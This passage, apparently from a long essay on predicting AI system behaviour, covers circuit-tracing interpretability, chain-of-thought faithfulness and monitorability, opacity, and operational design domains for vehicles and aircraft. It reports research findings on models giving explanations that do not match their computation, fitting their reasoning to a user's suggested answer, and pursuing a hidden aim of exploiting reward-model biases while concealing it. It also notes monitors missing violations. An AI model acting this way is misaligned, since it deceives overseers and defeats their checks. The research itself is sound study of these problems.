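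This arrangement does the network little harm, but it makes single neurons much harder for an engineer to interpret. A value of −0.5 in the first neuron could mean rain or French. The representation of rain is also distributed across both neurons, so the engineer would have to know the right combination to find it. Nobody has a list of the combinations in a real network or even knows how many there are.

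### Parts that change their role

Even with such a list, researchers would have to work out how the concepts affect one another. Lindsey and colleagues studied Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model that Anthropic released in October 2024. When they gave it the expression (4 + 5) * 3, they found components that respond to "4 + 5" and directly push the model towards answering "9", which would be wrong here. Other components respond to the multiplication still to come, and together with them the same "4 + 5" components start the steps that lead to 27. Someone who had studied the "4 + 5" components only in plain additions would have predicted the wrong effect.

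Removing a part of the model to see whether its output changes can also mislead. When asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, the model reaches "Austin" by two routes. One goes from Dallas to Texas and then to the capital of Texas, and the other connects Dallas to Austin directly. Lindsey and colleagues found such parallel routes in almost every case they examined. If an engineer blocks one route and the answer stays the same, the blocked route may still have contributed, because the other may have been enough by itself.

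### Tracing a single answer

Interpretability researchers try to work out how networks compute their outputs. A team at Anthropic used a method called circuit tracing, which deals with superposition by building a more readable model of the original network.

The researchers trained 30 million artificial units, called features, to reproduce the work of the neurons in Claude 3.5 Haiku. Training kept nearly all the features inactive, so that only about 235 on average were active for each word or word fragment. This makes each feature more likely to stand for one recognisable thing. People then labelled features by reading passages of text that activated them.

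For a given prompt, the researchers calculated how strongly each active feature contributed to the others and to the answer. The result is an attribution graph for that one answer. They removed the weak connections and grouped features with similar meanings by hand. They included whatever the features did not reproduce as "error nodes", which influence the answer but have no interpretation.

The graph describes the readable copy, so it is only a hypothesis about the original model. The researchers tested it by intervening in the original after they had fixed the labels and groups. When they suppressed the Texas features in the Dallas case and activated California features found with a prompt about Oakland, the model answered "Sacramento". When they suppressed the Dallas features instead, then, as the graph predicted, activity in the Texas features fell, the features for naming a capital hardly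 changed, and the model named other state capitals.

In another experiment, the researchers asked for a rhyming couplet whose first line ended in "grab it", and the model ended the second line with "rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active before the second line began, although the researchers had expected the model to choose the rhyme when it reached the end of the line. When they suppressed "rabbit" before that line began, the model wrote a line that led up to "habit". In a random sample of 25 other poems, the researchers inserted a planned word of their own, and the model ended its line with that word 70% of the time.

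These tests are better evidence than a plausible story about a diagram, but they are coarse. The researchers usually changed whole groups of features at once, and sometimes had to push them far beyond their natural strength. To make the model give a synonym instead of an antonym, they had to raise the synonym features to six times their activity in an ordinary request for a synonym. This proves that the features can control the answer, but is weaker evidence that they normally do. The team also found that its readable copies predicted an intervention's effects fairly well one layer later in the network, but the errors grew over further layers.

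Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They chose those prompts themselves, so the figure does not mean they can explain a quarter of what the model does. Even in the successful cases, they captured only a small fraction of the mechanism. Tracing a prompt took a trained person an hour or two when it went well, and the follow-up tests took longer.

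Some of the method's failures occurred because it took as given the model's attention, meaning which earlier words the model draws information from. For a multiple-choice question about the year the Second World War ended, the graph showed that the model chose option B because B was marked as correct, but not how the model identified 1945 as the right year. The team has since extended the method to attention, although many questions about it remain open.

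Other failures may be harder to repair. Lindsey and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that the model completes with the word "during" and looked for a feature that was active in all of them, but found none. Many narrower features each covered part of what a person would regard as one step, and the splitting got worse as the set of features grew. The researchers concluded that only an overwhelmingly large graph could describe the model's mechanisms faithfully.

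Researchers outside the team have adopted the method. Neuronpedia, a website for interpretability research, presents replications and extensions by people from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, EleutherAI, Goodfire AI and Decode. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) reports a preliminary result that a feature's connections to later parts of the network predict whether changing that feature will steer the model's behaviour. If this holds up, researchers could estimate the effect of some interventions before trying them.

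### Explanations that do not match the computation

A language model that could explain itself would save researchers a great deal of work. Lindsey and colleagues tested this with a sum. They asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for 36 + 59, and it answered 95. The attribution graph showed two parallel processes. One estimated the answer as "near 92". The other used only the last digits and something like a memorised table, in which a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 gives a number ending in 5. Together, the two processes produced 95.

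The researchers then asked the model how it had got the answer. Its reply described the method taught in schools, in which it had added 6 and 9 to get 15, carried the 1 and added the tens. The graph contained no sign of this method. Training explains the mismatch without assuming any intent to deceive. The model learned to explain sums by imitating explanations that people had written, but it learned to add through adjustments that reduced its errors, and nothing in training required its explanations to match how it added.

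Adding 41 and 52 involves no carrying, so the model's explanation gives no reason to expect an answer that is wrong by ten. The traced mechanism does, because a bad enough estimate of the sum's size would turn 93 into 83 or 103. Only testing can show how often this happens, but the graph, unlike the explanation, gives a forecaster a reason to test for it.

In another case, the written steps were misleading. The model had to work out the cosine of 23,423 and multiply it by 5, and the user said they had got 4. The graph showed that the model divided 4 by 5 and presented the result, 0.8, as the cosine. When the researchers changed the user's answer, the model's reasoning ended at the new answer each time. When they replaced the cosine with the square root of 64, which the model could work out, it gave 8 for that step whatever answer the user had suggested.

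Language models now routinely write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. According to Exame's *IA escreve justificativas falsas para as próprias respostas* (2026), a Brazilian news report, researchers at Anthropic tested in 2025 how often this text mentions a hint that changed the model's answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25% of such cases and DeepSeek R1 in 39%. These figures probably understate how faithful the reasoning is. Exame also reports that Kerem Zaman and Shashank Srivastava found in a 2026 paper that a hint can shape the written steps without being named in them. For some models, more than half of the explanations that didn't mention the hint were faithful by other measures.

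For prediction, the most useful test of an explanation is whether it helps a reader foresee the model's other answers. *Efficient Reasoning Training Does Not Always Harm CoT Faithfulness and Monitorability* (2026) measures faithfulness this way on seven kinds of prediction and decision task. Developers often train models to reason more briefly, because long reasoning is slow and expensive. This training mostly made the written reasoning less useful for predicting related answers, although some methods shortened it by 40% to 65% without that loss. The shortened reasoning still revealed about as often as before that a biasing cue had influenced the answer. An explanation can therefore reveal one influence on an answer and still be a poor guide to what the model will do next.

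More explanation can make supervision worse. Exame reports a simulation by the UK AI Security Institute in which one OpenAI model checked another's actions for violations. The checking model missed 19% of the violations when it had only the record of actions, and 51% when it also had the full reasoning. OpenAI did not publish the number of records or explain the result, and in other researchers' tests the reasoning helped the checker. A plausible justification may have made the checking model less likely to flag a violation, as it does with people, but this is a guess.

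### Reasoning that models do not write down

Written reasoning can help only if the model needs to write it. More capable models can solve harder problems without writing out their reasoning. *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (Wang, Low and colleagues, 2026), a study from OpenAI, relates this ability to perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text. Models with lower perplexity after initial training reason better without written steps, as do models with certain design changes. Later stages of training can also make a model better at controlling what its written reasoning contains. The researchers call these imperfect measures of how well people can monitor a model, but they expect monitoring through written reasoning to become harder as models improve.

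In *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, draganover (2026) gathers evidence that perplexity correlates strongly with what models can do without writing out their reasoning, and asks all leading laboratories to publish the relationship between the two. *Think Fast* (2026) proposes measuring this ability by the length of the tasks a model can complete when told to answer directly.

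A model might be unable to report all its reasoning even if it tried. Anthropic's summary of *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026) describes a small set of internal representations that Claude can report on and reason with, on top of a much larger amount of automatic processing. The two processes that added 36 and 59 would fit as automatic processing.

The loss of readable steps may matter less if developers can examine the model's internal activity. *Does Out-of-Sight Equal Out-of-Mind in CoT Monitorability?* (Ferreira, Aziz and Titov, 2026) compares how well a monitor can detect that a model relied on a hint when the model reasons in words and when it reasons in strings of numbers. Detection depended more on the type of task and the monitor's access to the model's internals than on whether the reasoning was in words. The result covers one kind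 of behaviour, on mathematics and question answering.

### What kind of understanding is missing

In *How the Machine 'Thinks'* (2016), the sociologist Jenna Burrell distinguished three reasons people call a system opaque. A company may keep its algorithm secret. A member of the public may lack the training to read code. Finally, a learned model's calculations, with their thousands of inputs and parameters, may not correspond to any chain of reasons that a person could follow. Publishing the model removes the secrecy, and education can supply the skill, but neither resolves the mismatch between the calculations and human reasoning.

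That mismatch makes the inside of a learned system hard to understand. *Liability Regimes in the Age of AI* (Fernández Llorca, Charisi and colleagues, 2022) considers how this affects an accident victim who must prove that an AI system was defective. Even if the maker hands over the source code, the trained parameters and all the data, an expert may be unable to work out how they combined to produce a decision.

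The philosopher Paul Humphreys had given a more general definition of opacity in *The Philosophical Novelty of Computer Simulation Methods* (2009). A process is opaque to a person at a given time if the person does not then know all the elements relevant to knowing the process. It is essentially opaque if the person, by nature, could never know them all. Humphreys was writing about computer simulations, which carry out far more steps than anybody could check.

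His definition is relative to the person, the time and what counts as relevant, and all three matter for prediction. An engineer who has a network's parameters can compute its output for any input, so in one sense the engineer lacks no relevant knowledge. But users want to forecast whether the output is right, and the computation doesn't show that. The knowledge relevant to that forecast may be a single fact about the mechanism, such as that the model works backwards from answers its users suggest, and an engineer can know this fact while the rest of the network remains opaque. So even if essential opacity would prevent anyone from understanding a network completely, an engineer might still understand enough of it to make a particular forecast.

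A more capable interpreter, such as an AI system that studies other AI systems, might understand parts of a learned system's internal process that no person could. People who couldn't follow its work would have to judge its reports by how often it had been right before.

### The argument from understanding to prediction

People who hold that a system must be understood before anyone can predict it rarely set out their reasoning in full. It can be reconstructed in five steps:

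1. To rely on a system sensibly, people must be able to predict when its results will be acceptable.
2. A record of past results supports predictions only about cases like those in the record.
3. The system will meet some cases unlike those in the record.
4. For such cases, only an understanding of how the system works can support a prediction.
5. So people can sensibly rely on the system in such cases only if they understand it.

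*Predictable Artificial Intelligence* accepts that the inside of a learned system is hard to understand, but rejects the assumption that prediction requires understanding it. An assessor, which predicts how well the system will perform, can use different inputs from the system itself. For example, a forecast of whether a self-driving car will make it through the mountains can use the weather report, which the car's own network never receives. Anyone can check such a forecast by seeing whether the car arrived, whereas an explanation of the car's driving can't be checked so directly.

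Alex John London makes a related case from medicine in *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions* (2019). Doctors prescribed aspirin for most of a century before anyone knew how it relieved pain, and they still prescribe lithium for bipolar disorder without being sure why it works. Trials show that both drugs work, which is a good reason to prescribe them. Many other treatments had a convincing rationale but turned out to be useless or harmful. London argues that when knowledge of causes is this incomplete, demonstrated accuracy can matter more than an explanation.

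Juan Durán and Karin Jongsma reach a similar position in *Who Is Afraid of Black Box Algorithms?* (2021). They hold that people are justified in believing the results of an opaque process if it reliably gives correct ones. Their evidence of reliability goes beyond a test score to include checks that the software does what its makers intended, tests of its robustness, its history of successes and failures, and the judgement of experts in the field. They add that a doctor may be justified in believing a result but still have to consider whether acting on it is right for the patient.

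These arguments refute the view that people should never rely on an opaque system. They do not count against the second step, and London's examples even support it. Trials of a drug justify giving it to patients like those in the trials. When a patient has failing kidneys or takes three other medicines, doctors look for trials with similar patients, and if there are none, they reason from what they know of how the body handles the drug.

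### How far a track record reaches

If a self-driving car completes 3,000 trips without a failure, a standard statistical rule gives 95% confidence that it fails on fewer than about one trip in 1,000, assuming that future trips come from the same mix as past ones. But if one trip in 10,000 involves a kind of junction that the car cannot handle, there is a 74% chance that none of the 3,000 trips included one. This does little harm as long as such junctions stay rare. If the operator moves the car to a city where one trip in 20 passes through such a junction, the failure rate rises to at least 5%, which is 50 times the limit calculated from the record.

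Fernández Llorca and colleagues describe the same problem in terms of training. Where the training data cover the possible inputs poorly, the learned function can take almost any value, so its outputs are unpredictable. Fitting the training examples too closely has a similar effect on inputs that fall between them.

In *How we measure alignment* (December 2026), OpenAI accepts that nobody can test a model in every situation it might encounter, and treats how well measurements carry over to unfamiliar situations as a central research question. Models can sometimes recognise a test, so they may behave differently in tests than in real use. OpenAI found that models which often reasoned about what a test was looking for respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests. Models with better test results still tended to behave better in real use, so the tests were useful for ranking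 models, but they did not give an accurate rate of misbehaviour in real use.

### Whether understanding helps beyond the record

The fourth step is the weakest, because it assumes that without a track record in the same conditions, we can predict a system only by understanding it. The medical AI that Bellot and colleagues imagined is a counterexample. Records of its ordinary patients could not show which treatment it would choose for people whose blood pressure a drug holds fixed. Someone who could read its learned model of the disease from its internals would know, but so would someone who tested it on a few cases with fixed blood pressure.

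Testing a system in the new conditions usually takes less effort than understanding it, but somebody has to think of the conditions first. Partial understanding helps testers decide which conditions to try. A tester who didn't know that blood pressure matters to the choice would not think of fixing it. In the cosine experiment, the graph showed that the model had worked backwards from the user's suggestion, so the researchers knew to vary the suggestion, and the results matched what the graph implied.

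A further experiment by Lindsey and colleagues shows how this might help with safety. Other researchers had trained a model to exploit known biases of a reward model, a program that scores answers during training. One bias was a preference for recipes containing chocolate. Training also penalised the model for mentioning the biases, so asking it about its aims would have revealed little. Inside the model, a feature that represented these biases was active in all 100 short conversations tested, most of which were unrelated to the biases, but in only one case when the same sentences appeared outside a conversation. The model also tended to add an unrequested verse to its poems. It had read that reward models like this, but had never been rewarded for it. Suppressing the features related to the biases cut the probability that it would begin such a verse from about 48% to 12%.

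Someone who knew about these features could have predicted that the model would try to get high scores from the reward model in situations not covered in its training. A record of the model adding chocolate to recipes would not have suggested that it would also add verses to poems. But the researchers already knew the model's hidden aim. Lindsey and colleagues warn that their method would probably miss many dangerous computations, so finding none should be only slightly reassuring.

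The best current interpretability tools are also least dependable outside a model's intended conditions, where understanding it may matter most. They rely on a readable copy of the model, which is itself a learned system trained on ordinary text and may fail on unusual inputs. The Anthropic team gave Claude 3.5 Haiku a request for password-stealing software in scrambled spelling and capitals. The model refused, but the researchers could not trace why, because nearly all the nodes in the graph for the scrambled words were error nodes. They think this probably happened because the prompt was so unlike the copy's training data.

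A forecaster can use internal measurements, such as the activity that Zhang and colleagues measured, without knowing what they mean, but must have checked them against past results. This approach falls between understanding the system and relying only on its track record. Such measurements can support predictions across a wider range of conditions than a test score can, but they too have been checked only under certain conditions, so the second step of the argument still applies.

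London instead recommends using an opaque system only for tasks on which trials have shown it to be accurate, which avoids the problem at the third step because few cases will then be unlike those in its record. This doesn't require a complete account of the network, but someone does need to know which differences between cases affect its output. For the skin-cancer classifier that relied on surgeons' ink, the approved conditions would have had to mention ink on the skin, which no dermatologist would have thought to include before finding out what the classifier was using.

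## How an operational design domain is written down

To restrict an opaque system to conditions in which it has proved accurate, operators need a written description of those conditions. This description, called an operational design domain (ODD), has to be precise enough for an engineer to decide whether a particular road, flight or image falls inside it. Engineers write an ODD in five steps: they list the conditions that could affect the system, set a range for each, state what the domain allows and excludes, tie every limit to something measurable, and trace the finished domain to the training and test data. Car makers have standards for the first four steps, while aviation engineers have concentrated more on the fifth.

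### Listing the conditions

Starting from a checklist makes engineers less likely to overlook a condition. For road vehicles, the international standard ISO 34503, *Road Vehicles* (2023), provides one. It applies mainly to levels 3 and 4 of driving automation, because a level 5 car has no limits to write down. According to *OpenODD*, a concept paper from the automotive standards association ASAM, ISO 34503 uses the taxonomy of BSI's standard PAS 1883.

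ISO 34503 sorts operating conditions into scenery, environment and dynamic elements. Scenery is everything that stays in one place, such as roads, junctions and signs. A drawbridge counts as scenery even though it opens, because its location doesn't change. The environment includes temperature, wind, rain, snow, airborne particles, light and the vehicle's data connection. Dynamic elements are the vehicle and other road users.

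Each heading branches into finer ones. For example, scenery includes the drivable area, the drivable area includes lanes, and lanes have markings, which may be clear, blurred, temporary or absent. Makers can add their own conditions if they justify where these belong in the taxonomy.

An entry includes everything that falls under it. A maker who lists only "rainfall" is claiming that the car can drive in a cloudburst. If the car can handle only light rain, the maker has to say so. A maker who lists a port as an allowed zone also includes every road and junction there except those the text excludes.

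### Limits that somebody can measure

ISO requires an objective measurement for every condition. "Light rain" becomes rainfall below 2.5 millimetres per hour, and "sharp bends" becomes a radius of curvature. A limit can also include a duration, such as no more than two minutes of heavy rain.

The text then includes a condition, excludes it, or makes it depend on another condition. In ISO's example, a car may travel at up to 70 km/h in dry weather but only 40 km/h in rain. At 60 km/h, this car is inside its domain until rain begins, so either the car or a remote dispatcher must be able to detect rain. A limit that neither can check during a journey is of little use for deciding when to slow down or stop.

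Writers must also decide how to treat conditions that the text doesn't mention. If the text leaves out tunnels, for example, they are inside the domain under a permissive definition and outside it under a restrictive one. A restrictive definition is safer when the writer forgets something, but it takes longer to write because the writer has to name everything the system may encounter.

ASAM designed OpenODD to express an operational design domain in a form that software can process. A program could check whether a recorded drive was inside the domain, list the test scenarios that a new version adds or removes, or estimate how often a vehicle will meet a given condition. For this to work, every condition must be clearly inside or outside the domain.

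A domain may allow passenger cars at a T-junction, but only a test scenario specifies what those cars do, for example that one pulls out suddenly. ISO asks makers to test inside the domain, across its boundary and outside it, where the system should not switch on. But according to ISO's summary of ISO 34503, the standard does not cover the basic test procedures or the monitoring requirements for each condition.

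### The place where the system will work

An ODD describes what a system can handle, but an operator also needs to know what a particular place is like. ISO 34503 calls the conditions where a system is meant to be used the target operational domain. The conditions around the vehicle at a given moment are its current operational domain. A city council buying a shuttle service could compare a description of its streets and weather with the ODD of each shuttle on offer.

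If the target domain includes conditions outside the ODD, ISO requires measures to handle them, such as a manoeuvre that brings the vehicle to a safe stop. People often also use "ODD" to mean the real surroundings, and ASAM warns against this because it obscures the system's limitations.

A system can meet its specification and still be of limited use in its target domain. The first version of LARD, the dataset of runway images, concentrated on airports with a single runway, but airports with two or more runways handle 80% of commercial air traffic, according to *LARD 2.0* (Bougacha, Delhomme and colleagues, 2026).

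### Aviation's data-centred approach

Car engineers describe a domain mainly to derive driving scenarios from it. Kaakai and colleagues instead use the domain to sort the data a learned component may receive. They divide its parameters into environmental (such as air temperature), operational (such as altitude) and system health (such as whether the component must keep working after a sensor fails). For each parameter, they record the allowed range and, where relevant, how often the values occur.

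They then sort data points by their position relative to the domain. The examples below come from their hypothetical takeoff component, whose model covers speeds up to Mach 0.4 and altitudes from sea level to 15,000 feet.

| Category | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Nominal | Well inside the domain | Mach 0.225 at 14,000 feet |
| Edge case | One parameter at its limit | Mach 0.1 at sea level |
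| Feasible corner case | Several parameters at their limits | Mach 0.4 at sea level |
| Infeasible corner case | Limits that cannot occur together | Standing still at 15,000 feet, where there are no runways |
| Outlier | Outside the domain | Mach 0.35 at 20,000 feet |
| Inlier | An outside point that a data error has moved inside | The same point, with the altitude wrongly scaled to 2,000 feet |
| Novelty | Inside only because the domain lacks a parameter | A takeoff in unusually warm air, if the domain omits temperature |

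The categories call for different safeguards. A simple range check will catch an outlier but not the altitude error, because 2,000 feet is an ordinary value. Kaakai and colleagues therefore suggest comparing that value with an independent measurement.

EASA, the European aviation regulator, has begun to turn its guidance into rules. On 10 November 2025, it published a proposal for detailed specifications on trustworthy AI, which it describes as a response to the European Union's AI Act. AIN's *EASA opens first artificial intelligence consultation* (2025) reports that this was the agency's first regulatory proposal on AI. EASA allowed ten weeks for comments on the proposed third issue of its concept paper, the last issue planned under its current AI roadmap.

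For a conference in September 2026, EASA drew up questions that authorities can ask applicants. The questions concern where the boundaries of the intended domain are, what the system is not for, and whether the evidence covers abnormal and edge-case conditions as well as normal ones.

EASA requires applicants to cover the whole ODD, but Stefani, Christensen and colleagues (2026) object in *From High-Dimensional Spaces to Verifiable ODD Coverage for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems* that this leaves open how an applicant can demonstrate completeness. *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026) finds limited guidance on turning assumptions about the whole system into requirements for its learned component.

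### The landing cone

The runway detector that Dario and colleagues tested has a domain small enough to examine in full. Ducoffe, Carrere and colleagues (2023), in *LARD*, drew on aeronautical standards to define a "generic landing approach cone", which limits the aircraft's position and attitude with six ranges:

| Parameter | Range | What it describes |
|---|---|---|
| Along-track distance | 0.08 to 3 nautical miles | Distance to the aiming point on the runway |
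| Vertical path angle | −2.2° to −3.8° | Steepness of the approach |
| Lateral path angle | −4° to 4° | Position left or right of the runway's centreline |
| Yaw | −10° to 10° | Direction of the nose relative to the runway |
| Pitch | −8° to 0° | Nose up or down |
| Roll | −10° to 10° | Bank to either side |

Besides clear daylight, the domain requires that the runway be fully visible to the camera and have the standard markings, including the "piano", a pattern of stripes near its start. The aircraft may be inside the approach cone of only one runway.

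Two of the position limits are angles, so the space they allow narrows towards the runway. The aircraft may be up to about 390 metres to either side of the centreline at 3 nautical miles, but only about 10 metres at the nearest allowed point. Using an angle instead of a distance in metres therefore makes one limit depend on another.

Only 64% of the training images that Dario and colleagues checked were inside the cone. One likely reason is that Ducoffe and colleagues generated the images by adding random variation from a bell curve to the centre of each range. A bell curve has no fixed limits, so some values would have fallen outside the range. An image also has to meet all six limits at once. If 93% of images met each limit, independently of the others, only about 65% (0.93⁶) would meet all six.

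### Half an image per cell

To measure how well data cover a domain, engineers can cut each range into intervals and count the examples in every combination. EASA suggests this kind of subdivision. If they cut each of the landing cone's six ranges into five equal intervals, they get

5⁶ = 15,625 cells.

The 7,868 images inside the cone average 0.5 per cell, so at least half the cells must be empty. If the images were spread uniformly at random, about 60% of the cells would be empty, because some would receive several images. The real share is probably higher, since the bell curve concentrates images near the centre of each range.

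The cells are not especially small, since each covers four degrees of yaw and more than half a nautical mile of distance. Dividing each range into ten intervals instead of five would give a million cells, while dividing it into three would give only 729, with almost 11 images each on average. A claim of full coverage therefore means little without the cell size.

The model can still work in cells that have no training data if it generalises from neighbouring cells. Empty cells are a more serious problem in the test data, which are needed to check that it does. The synthetic test set has 2,212 images, some of them outside the cone, so it can cover at most 14% of the cells.

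The images are also less varied than their number suggests. Those that Dario and colleagues kept for developing the model show only 27 runways, an average of about 291 images each. They used 22 runways for training and 5 for validation, with none in both sets, because images of the same runway are so alike that the validation score would have been misleading. Ducoffe and colleagues had aimed for a few hundred images per runway because with thousands the model might have learned the particular runways too closely, and a few dozen would have included fewer unusual positions. More images of the same 27 runways could fill every cell, but they would not show how the detector would perform on other runways.

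Synthetic images make both problems easier to fix because a developer can place the imaginary aircraft anywhere. Random sampling would need about 160,000 images, on average, to reach all 15,625 cells, but making one image for each cell in turn would take only 15,625. LARD 2.0 has about 110,000 images of runways at 260 airports. Bougacha and colleagues planned 30 aircraft positions for each of nearly 980 runways and used five programs to draw each view. That makes at most 29,400 different positions, or just under two per cell if engineers divide the new cone into cells in the same way. The number of runways has grown far more than the number of positions per cell.

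### Removing cells that do not matter

Each additional parameter multiplies the number of cells, so engineers look for combinations they can leave out. Stefani and colleagues developed a method for this and tried it on VerticalCAS, a system under development that tells pilots to climb or descend to avoid another aircraft. They divided the relative altitude of the two aircraft into 100 intervals, each aircraft's vertical speed into 32, and the time to their closest approach into 60. These four variables alone give more than six million combinations, whereas the team's earlier simulations produced 1.97 million records.

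The method first merges similar parameters where possible, such as the type and intensity of precipitation, then looks for relationships between the rest. For example, two aircraft a minute apart could still reach the same altitude from very different ones, while two aircraft seconds apart are in danger only if their altitudes are already close. Engineers can drop combinations that are physically impossible or harmless, while keeping any whose relevance is uncertain. This reduced the space to be tested by roughly 60%. The method also lists the cells that remain empty, which engineers can turn into new tests.

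The same 60% reduction would leave the landing cone with 6,250 cells. But that figure comes from how two aircraft approach each other, and a landing may have fewer harmless combinations.

Stefani and colleagues count a cell as covered once it contains a single test record. They accept that this coverage is necessary for showing correct behaviour but does not guarantee it, since a fault may not appear in the one case tested. Their rule also weights rare and common cells equally. Other researchers choose tests according to how often each condition occurs in use, which gives a better estimate of the overall failure rate but can leave rare and dangerous combinations untested.

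### Tracing data to the domain and back

To count the examples in each cell, engineers must link each example to the conditions it shows. *Bidirectional Traceability between Datasets and ODDs* (Rabe, 2026) proposes a process for making this link in both directions. Engineers describe the domain in ordinary language, identify its dimensions, and turn the description into a formal set of scenarios. They then find the examples that belong to each scenario, remove those that belong to none, and collect more where there are too few.

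Rabe proposes three checks on the result: every scenario should have some data, each should have enough, and the dataset as a whole should represent the domain without bias. Passing the first check is not enough, because a set of landing images could include one for every cell and still contain far too many views from the centre of the cone. Rabe has yet to apply the process to the large public driving datasets, so its effect on model accuracy is unknown.

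Checking the training data against the written domain revealed the 4,344 images outside the landing cone. Developers can also start from each written condition and check it against the data, but LARD's records omit the weather, so for that condition they have to rely on knowing that the image generator did not produce bad weather.

*How to design a dataset compliant with an ML-based system ODD?* (Cappi, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) writes down the operational design domain for landing twice, once for the whole system and once for the images. It translates constraints on the aircraft into properties of the images, and then into verifiable data quality requirements. For example, the aircraft's position and attitude determine where the corners of the runway should appear in an image. If a labelled corner is somewhere else, either the label or the recorded position is wrong.

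### Domains derived from recorded data

For some systems, experts cannot write the limits in advance because they do not know how the conditions interact. In *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data*, Christensen, Köster and colleagues (2026) work out the domain afterwards from records of acceptable operation.

Their method surrounds each recorded point *i* with a zone of influence. The influence α_i is 1 at the point itself and falls towards 0 with distance. For a new set of conditions *x*, the method combines the influences of all the points:

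α(x) = 1 − (1 − α₁(x)) (1 − α₂(x)) … (1 − α_N(x)).

If two recorded points each have an influence of 0.6 on the conditions *x*, their combined influence is 1 − 0.4 × 0.4, or 0.84. *x* is inside the domain if this value reaches a threshold. Engineers set the threshold so that the domain excludes no more than a chosen share of acceptable cases. Isolated points get narrower zones of influence than points with close neighbours. If engineers also have examples of conditions outside the domain, the method shrinks the nearby zones until none of those examples falls inside it.

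A simpler method would draw the convex hull, the tightest boundary without dents around all the data. But the hull also includes any gap in the middle. Christensen and colleagues tested this on collision-avoidance data by marking one region as outside the domain. The hull wrongly accepted 54.7% of test points from that region, compared with 4.2% for their method. Their method's rate fell to 0.55% when they gave it examples from the region.

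The main test compared the derived domains with the known domains of a vertical and a horizontal collision-avoidance system. More than 99% of the points that the method accepted were inside the known domain. But with the threshold set to exclude about 10% of acceptable cases like those in the records, the method accepted only 59% of the test points inside the vertical system's domain and 46% of those inside the horizontal system's. The recorded flights did not cover large parts of either domain.

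A derived domain shows where data are plentiful, not where the system is safe. It includes dangerous conditions if crews regularly flew in them and nobody labelled those records, and it leaves out safe conditions that nobody recorded. Christensen and colleagues therefore offer the method as a supplement to expert judgement. It is most useful for checking whether an expert's limits match actual operations, and for older systems that never had a written domain.

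### Conditions that nobody listed

Every method so far depends on the list of parameters, but ISO 34503 states that no practical ODD will cover everything in the target domain, and ASAM reports that PAS 1883 contains the same statement. ASAM therefore defines completeness relative to a reference taxonomy. If the taxonomy has 100 entries, the writer must decide whether each is inside or outside the domain. This prevents careless omissions, but it cannot help with a condition that is missing from the taxonomy. Even a restrictive definition can exclude a condition only if someone can recognise it as different.

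For example, an aircraft taking off in warm air has a lower Mach number than one at the same airspeed in cooler air. A model that receives only altitude and Mach number may therefore respond as if the aircraft were flying more slowly. Both inputs are within their ranges, so checking them against the written limits will not raise an alarm. Kaakai and colleagues note that monitoring may be unable to detect such cases, because engineers who knew to measure the temperature would have included it in the domain.

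Domains derived from data have the same weakness. Christensen and colleagues' method can find relationships between recorded variables, such as altitudes and speeds that do not occur together, so it cannot show that temperature matters if nobody recorded it.

Engineers can revise the list when testing or experience in service reveals missing parameters, and EASA's framework includes monitoring after deployment. Kaakai and colleagues add that an unlisted condition sometimes pushes the system's output outside its plausible range, where a check can catch it. Revisions and output checks both reduce the danger from unlisted conditions, but a revision helps only after somebody has noticed a problem.

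### Limits that depend on each other

Separate limits on each variable can allow a combination that nobody intended. The original landing cone, for example, permits the same range of roll at every distance, so engineers must either allow steep banking just above the runway or exclude banking that may be acceptable farther out.

LARD 2.0 replaces the single range of roll angles with three that depend on distance from the runway's threshold: up to 30° between 6,000 and 4,500 metres, 15° between 4,500 and 2,500 metres, and 10° between 2,500 and 280 metres. For cars, ISO 34503's conditional statements also make one limit depend on another condition, as with the lower speed limit in rain. So the objection applies mainly to badly written domains. But engineers still have to know which pairs of parameters matter, and even 20 parameters form 190 pairs.

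The measurements in an operational design domain (ODD) can depend on each other. Bougacha and colleagues found that when they rolled and then pitched an imaginary aircraft, its yaw relative to the runway also changed. An aircraft they placed within all the limits could therefore end up slightly outside one. Small differences in where map programs placed a runway had the same effect. The researchers added an "Extended ODD" for aircraft that exceed a normal limit but stay within twice its value, so that these cases would not count as violations.

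In tests, a detector trained only on runways inside the strict domain found 4,632 of the 8,178 runways in the extended zone. A second detector, trained on runways from both the strict domain and the extended zone, found 7,808. The second scored worse in the strict domain under the usual measure, but largely because that measure counted its correct detections in the extended zone as false alarms. Training slightly beyond the written boundary can therefore make a system less likely to fail abruptly when a measurement is a little off.

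### Conditions that matter to the model

An ODD describes conditions in terms that engineers understand, but the model may be sensitive to something else. LARD 2.0 provides unusually direct evidence of this because its images come from five programs that draw the same airports from the same positions, which makes the images equivalent under the ODD. Bougacha and colleagues trained a detector only on images from one of these programs, the flight simulator X-Plane. It did well on X-Plane images but poorly on those from the other four programs, because it depended on textures and the way X-Plane draws runways, which the ODD does not cover.

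Engineers can respond by describing the domain in terms closer to the model's input. They can set limits on brightness, contrast or blur, or translate the conditions into image properties, as Cappi and colleagues do. This would help with glare or a dirty lens. A limit for "looks like X-Plane" is harder to write because nobody knows which details of the texture the network relied on.

They can also vary whatever the domain leaves unspecified. The detector that Bougacha and colleagues trained on all five sources had the best average performance, and leaving out any one source made the average worse. A model trained on varied images is less likely to depend on the peculiarities of one source, even if nobody can name those peculiarities. However, all five sources are artificial, and these experiments did not test the detectors on photographs from real landings.

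## How a system detects that it has left its domain

A written domain protects people only if a component checks, while the system is running, that the system is still inside it. Engineers call this component a runtime monitor. It rejects inputs or outputs that it classifies as unsafe to trust. Dario and colleagues match one kind of monitor to each of the boundaries they drew around a learned system: the written domain, the training distribution and the model scope.

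### Rules on measured conditions

An operational design domain (ODD) monitor compares measurements with the written limits. The runway detector's monitor takes the aircraft's position from satellite navigation and its attitude from inertial sensors. From these it calculates the six values that define the landing cone, and it rejects the image if any of them is out of range. It never examines the image itself. Because the rules are explicit, engineers can verify them and regulators can certify them.

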